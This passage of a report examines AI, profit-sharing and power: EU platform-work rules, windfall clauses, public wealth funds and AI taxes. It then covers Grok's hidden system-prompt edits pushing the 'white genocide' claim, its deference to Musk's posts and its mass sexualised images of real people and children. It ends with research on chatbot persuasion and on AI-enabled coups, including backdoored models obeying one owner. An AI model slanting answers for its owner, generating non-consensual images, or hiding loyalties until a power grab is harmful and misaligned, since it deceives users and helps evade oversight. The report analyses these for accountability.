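If domination is a problem because nobody has to answer for a decision, the obvious remedy is to require someone to. The EU adopted such a requirement in October 2024 in its Platform Work Directive, which *A window of opportunity at risk* says should protect more than 28 million people. A directive sets out what member states' laws must achieve, and they had until 2 December 2026 to write this one into national law.

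The directive requires platforms to tell workers which automated systems they use and the main factors behind those systems' decisions, including how they set pay. A worker can ask for an explanation of any decision about her that software makes or supports, and discuss it with a human contact. For the most serious decisions, such as suspending her account or refusing to pay her, the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. She can ask for a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. If the decision breached her rights, the platform must correct it or compensate her.

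Under the directive, only a human may suspend or close an account. An employee who approves 500 suspensions a day would satisfy this rule but change very little, so the directive also requires the people who oversee automated decisions to have the training and authority to overrule them. It protects these people from dismissal for doing so.

These rights also cover self-employed workers, which matters because courts disagree about whether drivers are employees. The directive requires countries to presume that a platform worker is an employee when the facts suggest that the platform controls her work, unless the platform can prove otherwise. In January 2026, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal refused to treat all Uber drivers as employees, according to Eurofound's *Uber ruling Dutch court rejects blanket employee status for drivers* (2026). A driver who remains self-employed would still have the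 right to an explanation and a human review.

The rules on pay are weaker than those on suspension. Software can still set the price of every trip, and Uber could cut pay as long as it explained the change. Drivers could not block the change, but an explanation would help them find out whether Uber personalises their offers, which currently takes a lawsuit.

Some countries were not ready for the deadline. CMS's *From gig to guarantee*, written before the deadline, reported that Hungary had taken no steps to put the directive into law. In a country that has missed the deadline, drivers generally cannot enforce the new rights directly against a private company and have to rely on older data protection law.

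The directive covers only work done in the EU. It does not cover drivers in London or a labeller in Nairobi who trains a chatbot for European customers. For African moderators, *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (2026) instead tries the European data protection law that the Uber drivers used to get their records.

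## Windfall clauses and public wealth funds: proposals to share the profits

The EU's directive entitles platform workers to explanations, but not to any of the platforms' profits. Other proposals would distribute the profits of AI more widely. A company could promise part of its profits in advance, the public could own shares in AI companies, the people whose data trains the models could bargain for payment, or governments could tax the companies. The choice matters most if labour's share of income falls far, because most people would then depend on what the owners of the machines pass on to them.

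### The Windfall Clause

O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI companies sign a contract to give away part of their profits if those profits ever become enormous. They measure a company's yearly profit before tax against gross world product, the output of the whole world economy. The obligation rises in brackets, like an income tax:

| Slice of profit, as a share of world output | Part of that slice the company gives away |
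|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

For a profit *P* in the third bracket and world output *W*, the payment is

0.01 × 0.009*W* + 0.20 × (*P* − 0.01*W*).

Suppose world output is $120 trillion, roughly today's level, and one company makes $3 trillion in profit. It owes nothing on the first $120 billion, $10.8 billion on the next $1.08 trillion, and $360 billion on the remaining $1.8 trillion. In total it owes about $371 billion, or 12% of its profit. That would give everyone in the world about $45. If the money went only to the 800 million or so people in extreme poverty, each would get about $460, a large sum for someone living on less than $3 a day.

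A company making $1.2 trillion in profit, several times what any company has earned, would give away less than 1% of it. The brackets apply to each company separately, so one company earning $10 trillion would owe about $1.8 trillion, but ten companies earning $1 trillion each would owe $88 billion between them. The clause therefore insures against one company dominating, but would raise very little if AI companies keep competing as they have so far.

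A windfall clause needs only the company's agreement, and signing early costs the company little. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in a shorter paper of the same title, imagined a company with a 1% chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060. They put the expected cost in 2019 at $649 million. Their discount rate of 10% seems to give about $1 billion, but either figure is small for a large technology company. Signing gets harder as a company succeeds, because the expected cost rises as large profits become more likely. OpenAI and Anthropic are now worth more than a trillion dollars each, and their investors can hardly regard vast profits as a remote possibility. Valenti, who posted a proposal for an "intelligence dividend" on the Effective Altruism Forum, writes that the clause "has mostly sat on the shelf".

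### Would a company keep the promise?

American courts can enforce a promise to a charity even if the charity gives nothing in return. O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest ways to close obvious loopholes, such as counting profits that a company moves to a subsidiary and the proceeds if it sells its AI business. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, a legal analysis, warns that the remedies for breach under English law may be so weak that nobody could enforce the clause in practice.

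The company in the example above could spend $100 billion on escaping a single year's payment and still save far more than it spent. Spending more on lawyers would probably stop being worthwhile well before that, because a judge can only consider so many arguments. But the company could also lobby to change the law, or offer the recipients a smaller sum immediately to avoid years in court. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that a company with such profits would be among the most powerful actors in the world, and might bribe or threaten officials.

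OpenAI, which helped fund the 2020 report, had already made a similar promise when it capped its investors' returns. It dropped the cap in 2025 without breaking a contract, because the people with the authority to change it agreed to. A windfall clause would be safer if changing it required the consent of an independent recipient that was willing to sue and could afford to.

That recipient does not yet exist on the necessary scale. O'Keefe and colleagues want the money to benefit people everywhere, which they see as the clause's main advantage over a national tax, but they leave open who would distribute it. The Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust* describes one attempt to solve this problem, a project to build a safety net open to everyone in the world. Yelizarova, in *The Missing Institution*, argues for a global dividend on behalf of the same project. The project would still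 need companies or governments to pay in.

If the company chooses the recipients, its executives gain influence over hundreds of billions of dollars. Larks argues in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* that this influence would give them a personal reason to reach the windfall first and to take more risks to get there.

### The Alaska Permanent Fund

A public fund that owns shares does not depend on a company keeping a promise each year. Supporters usually point to Alaska, where voters amended the state constitution in 1976 to put at least a quarter of the state's royalties from oil and other minerals into a permanent fund. The fund invests in shares, bonds and property around the world. It holds more than $80 billion, or over $100,000 for each of Alaska's roughly 740,000 residents.

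Since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident, including children, a yearly dividend from the fund's earnings. The dividend was $1,000 in 2025, and the record was $3,284 in 2022, which included a one-off payment for energy costs. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend did not reduce overall employment but did increase part-time work.

Alaska's constitution stops politicians from spending the fund's principal, but it does not protect the dividend. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money set aside for the dividend, and the state supreme court upheld the veto the following year. Under the formula that Alaska then abandoned, the 2025 dividend would have been more than three times as large. People who rely on a public dividend therefore depend on each year's budget decisions.

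Norway's fund is far larger. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, puts it at over $2 trillion, or about $390,000 per citizen. Norway spends part of the return through its government budget instead of sending people cheques.

Alaska and Norway built their public wealth funds on oil they already had rights to, so neither had to take anything from shareholders. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, argues that AI companies are a poor fit for this model because they differ so much from the industries that usually pay for such funds. Senator Bernie Sanders argues that AI is a public resource too, because it rests on "the collective knowledge of humanity". That is a reasonable argument for paying the public something, but it does not establish how much. Investors also paid for the chips, electricity and engineers needed to build the models.

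Alaska invests its oil money in a broad mix of assets, which makes its residents less exposed to the price of oil. But a fund full of AI shares would do badly if the AI boom ended. It still makes some sense as insurance for office workers, because the shares would probably be worth most if AI had taken their jobs.

### Five per cent or fifty

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first suggested a government stake to the Trump administration in early 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. In April 2026 the company published *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, which called for a public wealth fund covering every citizen, "including those not invested in financial markets" (quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*). The paper calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". By July OpenAI was discussing a gift of 5% of its shares. TechSpot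 reported that Altman and other executives had suggested that each leading American AI company make the same contribution to a fund modelled on Alaska's.

President Trump told reporters in June that a public stake "would be a beautiful thing", according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). He has discussed voluntary stakes, but no details of the talks were public as of July, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026).

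On 18 June Sen. Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would make the largest American AI companies hand over half their stock to a sovereign wealth fund. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that the fund could start by paying everyone in America more than $1,000 a year if it paid out 5% of its value. The arithmetic is correct, as the table shows. The table uses populations of 342 million for America and 8.3 billion for the world, and values OpenAI at $1.25 trillion.

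| Stake | Value | Yearly payout at 5% | Per American | If shared worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $62.5 billion | $3.1 billion | $9 | $0.38 |
| 5% of all the companies in Sanders's estimate | $700 billion | $35 billion | $102 | $4 |
| 50% of the same companies | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,023 | $42 |

For the 5% version to pay $1,000, those companies would have to become ten times as valuable, reaching about $140 trillion, which is roughly what all the world's listed companies are worth today. OpenAI's offer is therefore mostly symbolic unless AI companies come to dominate the economy.

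OpenAI pays no dividends, and young companies generally need their cash for chips, so a fund would have to sell shares to pay out 5% of its value each year. In the Sanders version, this could mean selling $350 billion of shares in the first year, around three times what Anthropic raised in its listing. A fund that sold 5% of its remaining shares each year would have given up about half its shares and votes after 14 years.

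A voluntary stake needs a legal route and the consent of every company that contributes. No such route existed in June, when *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) described the plans. The government's 9.9% stake in Intel is a limited precedent, because Intel received grants in exchange. Sanders's bill would need the agreement of Congress and probably Trump to become law. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* notes that companies or shareholders might then challenge it as unconstitutional. The Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property. If the courts treated the transfer as a taking rather than a tax, the government might have to pay the full $7 trillion value of the shares.

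Shares that a fund already holds bind a company more firmly than a promise does. The company cannot withhold the fund's portion of any dividend or of the proceeds from a sale of the business. It can still reduce the fund's percentage by issuing new shares, unless the law or a contract prevents that.

None of these American plans would pay foreigners anything. Sanders's bill might cost some of them money, because it would also halve foreign shareholders' stakes in each company. Norway's fund, for example, owns shares in Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia. Other governments can buy shares in listed AI companies, as Norway does, but they must pay full price, and the countries with the most reason to want such insurance are the least able to afford it.

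### Shares with votes and without

Critics object that a dividend does not change who controls AI. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that their own proposal would share the profits of AI but not the power to direct it. Even if the company paid in shares, they would carry no votes. A 5% stake in OpenAI would also give little control, since only the OpenAI Foundation can appoint the company's directors.

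Sanders wants to change who is in control. Under his bill, a seven-member commission would use the fund's votes to block decisions that hurt the public. The president would nominate the members from a bipartisan list, and the Senate would confirm them. The bill also gives the government seats on company boards. This would move power to the federal government, which in 2026 was already trying to punish one AI company for refusing a contract. A president who got his allies onto the commission would have a say in what every major model could be used for.

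Ownership also gives the government a reason to be lenient. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that a government with a stake in OpenAI would have a financial interest in whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. At a valuation of $3 trillion, even a 2% stake would be worth $60 billion, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026). The American Action Forum, a free-market think tank, fears that a government shareholder would protect established companies from new competitors. Zuckerman suspects that AI companies may be seeking insurance against regulation and their struggle to make a profit. That would explain why OpenAI is offering something its investors would normally resist.

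Non-voting shares combined with a separate regulator look safer than either plan, because the fund can pay dividends without having votes and the regulator can stop a dangerous release without owning shares. The government would still have a financial interest, but different officials would be responsible for the money and for safety. The fund alone would not address control, so the critics are right that it cannot replace a law.

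### Bargaining over training data

*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that the people who produce information negotiate with AI companies as a group. Information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero however much it cost to produce. A medical researcher who withholds one article has no bargaining power, because the model will be nearly as good without it. If every medical journal withheld its new articles together, a company selling AI to hospitals would have a reason to pay for them.

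In their plan, journalists, scientists, artists or whole communities would pool the rights to their data and appoint an organisation to bargain for them. It could negotiate payment, what a company may use the data for and what the company must report. Unlike a dividend, this would allow the suppliers to refuse to let their work train a product they objected to.

The suppliers first have to agree among themselves, and each has a reason to sell separately. They may also need the government's permission, because competition law often treats sellers who agree on a common price as a cartel. Vincent and colleagues therefore ask for "safe harbor" rules to protect such groups. Researchers would also need better ways to measure how much a given body of data contributes to a model.

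Acting together, authors and publishers secured a large settlement in 2025. Anthropic agreed to pay them $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, for downloading their books from pirate libraries. Few of them could have afforded to sue alone. But Anthropic was paying for the piracy. The judge had ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, so a company that buys one copy of each book might owe the authors nothing more.

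A licence would bind a company until it expired, and the suppliers could ask for more at renewal, but they would have much less power over data that companies already have. Licensing therefore suits newspapers, which produce something new every day, better than novelists whose main work is already in the models. A publisher in Nairobi or São Paulo could join, so some of the money would reach other countries. Licensing would do little for a Kenyan data labeller, who usually hands over the rights to her work as she does it, or for someone who has never published anything and so has little to sell.

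### Which taxes distort least?

Payments funded by taxes can reach people who have no data to sell. OpenAI's April paper proposed higher capital gains taxes for top earners and corporate taxes on AI earnings, according to The Decoder. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in June that a tax on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could fund a universal basic income, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026) reported. In January he had warned billionaires that they would get a bad tax "designed by a mob" if they did not support a good one, according to Fortune (2026).

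Opponents say such taxes would slow useful investment. Whether they would depends largely on how the tax is designed. Suppose a company can spend $100 million on a data centre and get $112 million back a year later, and its investors want a return of at least 10%. A 25% tax on the $12 million profit leaves them $9 million, or 9%, so the company doesn't build it. Now suppose the company can deduct the whole $100 million at once, which saves it $25 million in tax, and then pays 25% tax on the full $112 million. The investors put in $75 million and get back $84 million. They still earn 12%, so the company builds the data centre.

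Economists call the second version a cash-flow tax. It makes the government a silent partner that pays a quarter of the cost and takes a quarter of the return. American law already allows companies to deduct the cost of chips and other equipment immediately, so a higher tax on AI profits might deter less investment than opponents expect. The main difficulty is that a company without profits has nothing to deduct the cost from, so it would need a refund or have to wait for its tax saving.

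Sanders's bill would instead tax shares. A tax on existing shares cannot discourage past investment, though it may frighten investors who expect another. New shares are the larger problem. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) reports that a company issuing them would have to give the government half. If investors put $10 billion into a company, the government would own half of whatever that money produced without paying half the cost, so the investment would have to add $20 billion to the company's value before the private owners broke even. Google could avoid much of this by investing its own profits, but OpenAI could not because it depends on outside money.

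A tax on compute or on each use of a model is easier to collect, but economists generally like it less. Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed in 1971 that, under certain assumptions, a government should not tax what businesses buy to produce other things. A compute tax would fall on a university that makes no profit as well as on a company that makes billions, and some firms would choose a worse method to avoid it.

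Some economists make an exception for automation. Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles concluded that a tax on robots can be worthwhile, but only until workers too old to change occupation have retired. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that in the 2010s the United States taxed labour at 25% or more, and software and equipment at only about 5%. At those rates, a worker who costs $100 before tax would cost a firm $125, while software priced at $110 would cost it $115.50. The firm would buy the software even though it is more expensive before tax. Cutting taxes on wages would correct this without a special tax on AI, but the government would have to raise the money elsewhere.

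In *AI Dividends Without Taxing Compute, Automation, or Equity*, Vincent (2026) proposes taxing companies according to how much their models depend on shared data. A company would owe the tax by default, but could avoid it by showing which data its model's abilities came from. This makes the company responsible for measuring that dependence, which it can do with far more knowledge than the tax office has of how the model was trained.

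Companies can decline to sign a windfall clause but cannot opt out of a tax, though they can lobby for the tax's repeal or move their profits abroad. A US tax would also send little money to countries like Kenya. Kenya cannot easily tax an American company's profits or chips in Virginia, but it can tax what Kenyans buy, and it already charges value added tax on digital services from abroad. Kenyan customers probably pay much of that tax through higher prices, so the kind of AI tax that poorer countries can collect most easily also takes the least from companies' profits.

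## Grok: an owner's influence over what users are told

Even if the profits of AI were shared, its owners could still decide what a chatbot tells people. The clearest example so far is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Musk also controls the social network X, where anyone can tag Grok in a public argument and everyone can read its answer. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users at the end of 2025, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026).

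### How a company shapes a chatbot's answers

A language model first learns from its training data, mostly text from websites and books, so a company can bias the model's answers by choosing what to include. In June 2025 Musk said xAI would use Grok to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" and then train a new model on the result. This method is slow, since training a leading model takes months, and it is hard to predict how a change in the data will affect any one answer.

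Feedback is a more precise means of influence. Kenyan labellers and others provide it by picking the better of two chatbot answers, but whoever writes their guidelines decides what "better" means. If the guidelines favour answers that treat a disputed claim as settled, the model learns to answer that way, and the finished product contains no written rule that anyone could find.

The quickest method is to change the system prompt, a set of instructions, normally hidden from users, that the company places before the user's first message. It might include the date, a request for short answers or a ban on certain topics. Rewriting it takes minutes and affects every new conversation at once. It needs no chips or training, so one employee with access can do it.

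### The "white genocide" replies

For several hours on 14 May 2025, Grok brought up attacks on white farmers in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on X. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that when a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics, Grok gave them and then discussed the farmers. There is no genocide of white people in South Africa. Farm murders kill a few dozen people each year, out of more than 25,000 murders nationwide. But Musk, who was born in South Africa, had accused its leaders of "openly pushing for genocide of white people", as SpaceDaily reported. When a user asked why Grok was obsessed with the topic, it replied that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the subject.

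xAI partly confirmed this. It said that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The change had bypassed the company's review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI promised extra checks, a round-the-clock monitoring team, and the publication of Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code.

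The company has documented that the instruction existed, but it did not say who wrote it or why. Many people inferred that Musk had ordered it, because the message matched his views. The evidence is equally consistent with an employee writing it to please him, and it does not rule out an employee writing it to embarrass him.

In a similar incident in February, users found a line in the system prompt that told Grok to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an employee for that change too, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) pointed out. Both changes favored Musk's side of an argument, which is weak evidence that some of his staff thought he would welcome them. Even if xAI's account is correct, one person could change what Grok told everyone on X, and nobody at the company stopped it for hours.

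### Answers that looked up Musk's opinions

xAI released a new model, Grok 4, on 9 July 2025. Users soon noticed that it sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering questions about subjects such as abortion, immigration or the war in Gaza. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, paid $22.50 for an account and asked whom Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, demanding a one-word answer. On his first attempt, the list of searches that Grok displayed included one for Musk's posts about Israel, Palestine, Hamas or Gaza.

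Nobody found an instruction telling Grok to search for Musk's opinions. The system prompt instructed Grok to look for sources representing "all parties/stakeholders" in a controversy, and a commenter in the forum thread *Grok searches for Elon Musk's opinion on controversial questions* wondered whether the model sometimes misread that phrase. xAI gave a different explanation, quoted in Willison (2025). It said that when someone asked "What do you think?", the model had no opinion of its own to report but had information identifying it as Grok 4, made by xAI, so it searched for what xAI or Musk might have said. xAI then changed the system prompt to discourage this and posted the new text on GitHub.

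Grok's searches for Musk's posts are well documented, since several people reproduced them. Whether anyone at xAI wanted the searches can only be inferred, and xAI's explanation is plausible. Feedback during training could also have taught the model to defer to Musk, and an outsider could not tell which explanation is correct. In either case, a user who asked about abortion got an answer based partly on the owner's posts. An owner can therefore influence a chatbot's answers without ordering anyone to change them.

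### Can a chatbot change people's minds?

None of this shows that Grok changed anyone's opinion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, is the largest study of whether chatbots can do so. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with a model that the researchers had told to argue for a set position. The typical conversation lasted nine minutes. The researchers measured the effect as the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group that had no such conversation.

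The average effect was 9.4 points. Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, but the researchers estimated that ten times as much compute would add only 1.6 points. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, probably about the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage. OpenAI may not have intended this. A routine update can evidently make a chatbot much more persuasive without its users knowing.

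Deliberate training also made chatbots more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which reply would do most to change a person's mind. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one the second model scored highest. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Companies like xAI are therefore not the only ones that can build persuasive AI. But xAI has an audience that comes to its chatbot with questions, which most propagandists lack.

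The most effective system prompt, an instruction to use facts and evidence, had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction just to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the user's moral values did worse than the simple prompt, and giving the model information about the user never added more than a point. An owner's influence could therefore be much harder to notice than it was in May 2025. People spotted the "white genocide" replies because they had nothing to do with the question, whereas a relevant reply full of facts looks like a good answer.

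This persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. A separate AI model, whose ratings agreed fairly closely with those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all the claims as accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, it rated 62% of claims as accurate when the prompt asked for facts and 78% with other prompts. The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining all the most persuasive features would move people by 15.9 points. It would make about 22 factual claims in a conversation, 30% of them (six or seven) inaccurate. The average chatbot in the study made 5.6, 16% of them (about one) inaccurate.

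The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. An owner who wanted to sway opinion would have little reason to order lies, since selecting true facts that favor one side might work just as well.

Six of the same researchers worked on a follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). It tested newer models, including Grok 4.20, against human debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

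| Human persuaders | Effect in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage came from writing more text, faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. In another experiment, it was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for the charity Save the Children. Canvassers usually work face to face, so a written chat put them at a disadvantage, but the result shows that AI can change people's behavior as well as their answers on a rating scale.

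### From one conversation to a vote

In the 2025 study, the researchers paid participants and chose the topic for them. Outside a study, few people would spend nine minutes on arguments about a policy they had not asked about. People would also hear opposing arguments from friends, newspapers and rival campaigns.

The effect also fades, with between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's original effect remaining a month later. If a chatbot moves people by 10 points, 4 of those points last until election day, and only one user in 20 has such a conversation, the average user moves by 0.2 points. Even someone who had the conversation might go from 30 to 34 and still oppose the policy. She also votes for a party or a candidate, usually for many reasons besides that policy.

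The closest test of hidden influence in ordinary use is a November 2026 field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. It randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert persuasion had little effect on political views. One likely reason is that people rarely discuss economic policy with a chatbot.

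This is better evidence about everyday chatbot use than the survey experiments, and it makes the most alarming predictions less likely. It applies less well to Grok on X, where users tag the chatbot to settle political disputes and thousands may read the reply. Nobody has run a comparable experiment there. Even a small effect could matter in a close election, especially if a chatbot pushed tens of millions of users in the same direction.

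### Sexualised images of real people

The most serious harm from Grok so far came from sexualized images, not political opinions. In late December 2025, X began letting users alter photographs by typing a request to Grok. People asked it to undress women and children or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. In the next nine days, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

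The three New York Times reporters used AI models to classify 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 1.8 million of the total were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images and estimated that there were about three million sexualised images of men, women or children. Its definition included anyone in underwear or swimwear, which helps explain the higher figure. Neither count measured how many of the people had consented. Musk had sued the group in 2023, so it was not neutral, but the newspaper's separate estimate was also more than a million.

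The group found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, which implies about 23,000 in total. With so few cases, sampling error alone means the true number could be between about 19,000 and 28,000. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 images were still accessible, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*.

Some of the women were actresses, musicians or influencers, while others seemed to be ordinary users of X. One woman told Grok to delete a picture of her, writing "I didn't give you my permission". Previously, people had usually needed a specialised website to make such pictures. On X, strangers could make one in reply to a woman's own post, where her friends and colleagues would see it.

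On 8 January, X limited the feature to paying customers, who could still make such images for almost a week. X then announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's separate app and website still let users make sexual images in private.

xAI could clearly have prevented much of this, because X's later restrictions sharply reduced it. Internal documents suggest that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. It is less clear whether Musk wanted the scandal. On 6 January, X's head of product boasted of the highest engagement in the company's history but did not mention the images. Vergnolle writes that xAI removed safeguards or never built them for the sake of "speed, edginess, and market value". That is a reasonable inference from the company's actions, but none of this shows that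 anyone planned for users to undress children in images.

### Regulators and the EU ban

Several countries blocked Grok, and governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations. Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, began its inquiry in January. In October it moved on to deciding whether X broke the law, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The same article cites Reuters findings that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented.

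The EU's Digital Services Act already required very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. X published three annual reports, but Vergnolle found that none assessed Grok and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The European Commission was still investigating in early December. X had restricted the feature in about two weeks, but regulators in London and Brussels had not reached a final decision after almost a year.

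On 2 December 2026 the EU began to ban the tools themselves, through an addition to the AI Act. The text, quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), prohibits AI systems that make realistic material showing an identifiable person's "intimate parts", or showing the person in sexually explicit activities, without that person's explicit consent. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

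An app whose purpose is to undress people in images is illegal. A general chatbot like Grok breaks the law if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result of its design and it lacks reasonable safeguards against them. Individual users break the law only if they use a system to make such images. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though small companies face the lower of the two. Victims can complain to the authorities or go directly to court, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*.

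The ban makes companies responsible before an image exists, which matters because deleting a picture does not undo the humiliation of having colleagues see it. However, many of Grok's pictures showed women in bikinis, and the ban may not cover these because its wording refers to "intimate parts". The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the ban applies, which are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

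Enforcement also had a poor start. Nine of the ten most popular "nudification" sites were still accessible in the EU after the ban began, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reported that 81 members of the European Parliament had warned a week earlier that Belgium, Austria and Croatia had no proper framework for enforcing the ban. Because fines have little effect on anonymous websites outside Europe, the Commission has also asked Apple, Google and Meta what they are doing to keep such apps out of their stores, search results and social networks. The ban is much easier to enforce against xAI, which has customers and revenue in the EU.

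### How outsiders could detect a hidden change

A change in how a chatbot describes an election is harder to notice than a photograph altered to undress someone. Publishing the system prompt helps because journalists can compare each new version with the last. They can also ask the chatbot to repeat its instructions and check the reply against the published text. But the company decides when to update that text, and outsiders cannot confirm that it is the version in use.

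The text also omits most of what shapes an answer, including the training data, the guidelines for feedback, and how X ranks the posts that Grok finds when it searches. Grok 4's tendency to look up Musk's opinions was not in its instructions, and people discovered it only because the chatbot displayed its searches.

A more reliable method is to ask the same questions regularly and count how many answers favour each party. Suppose a researcher asks Grok a question about immigration 200 times in March, and 20 answers favour one party. When she repeats the test in April, the count is 40. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in only about one comparison in 200, so something has probably changed. Detecting a shift from 10% to 11% would take about 15,000 answers on each date. She could also ask rival chatbots the same questions to check whether the news had changed rather than the model.

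Such a test shows that the answers changed, but not why. Asking the chatbot is not much help because language models often give made-up explanations for their own behaviour, although Grok's statement in May 2025 that its creators had instructed it was apparently correct. To establish intent, an investigator would need the company's internal records, including those showing who edited the system prompt and what the feedback guidelines rewarded. Unlike a researcher with a $22.50 account, a regulator or a court can demand these records.

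Testing also works only for questions somebody thinks to ask. A company could give slanted answers only to users in one region or in the last week of a campaign. It could also train a model to behave normally until its owner needed help in a struggle for political power, and such a model might pass every test outsiders ran beforehand.

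## AI-enabled coups: how a small group could seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could help a small group illegally take control of a state. It was published by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of very advanced AI. Part of the argument concerns a model that behaves normally until its owner needs help in a power struggle. The report considers AI that surpasses top human experts at planning, weapons design and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. AI hacking is already well advanced, but no army has robots like that yet.

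### People who can refuse

The argument has four steps:

1. Nobody can seize or run a country alone. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers.
2. Those people can refuse, which limits what a leader can do.
3. Advanced AI could do their work.
4. Developers could make AI that obeys one person and does not refuse.

If all four are true, someone could take over a country without winning many supporters, and strikes or civil disobedience might not dislodge them afterwards.

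The failed 1961 coup in Algiers supports the claim that refusal matters. That April, a group of French generals seized the city to stop President de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. Elite regiments backed them, but much of the army in Algeria consisted of conscripts. De Gaulle went on radio and television and forbade every soldier to carry out the generals' orders. Conscripts heard him on their transistor radios, many refused to cooperate, and the coup collapsed within days. Many senior officers had also held back, so the conscripts' refusal was not the only reason the coup failed.

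The broadcast probably worked partly because each conscript knew that the others had heard it too. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) cites research by the political scientist Naunihal Singh on how expectations decide coups. Units are more likely to obey the plotters if they expect others to support the plotters and see signs that the plotters are in control. A drone that follows its commander regardless would act the same way whatever the other drones did.

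Even among people, refusal to follow orders is not a dependable check on power. In October 1973, President Nixon ordered the Justice Department to fire the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general and his deputy resigned rather than do it, and the next official in line carried out the order. But the resignations caused an uproar, and Nixon left office ten months later.

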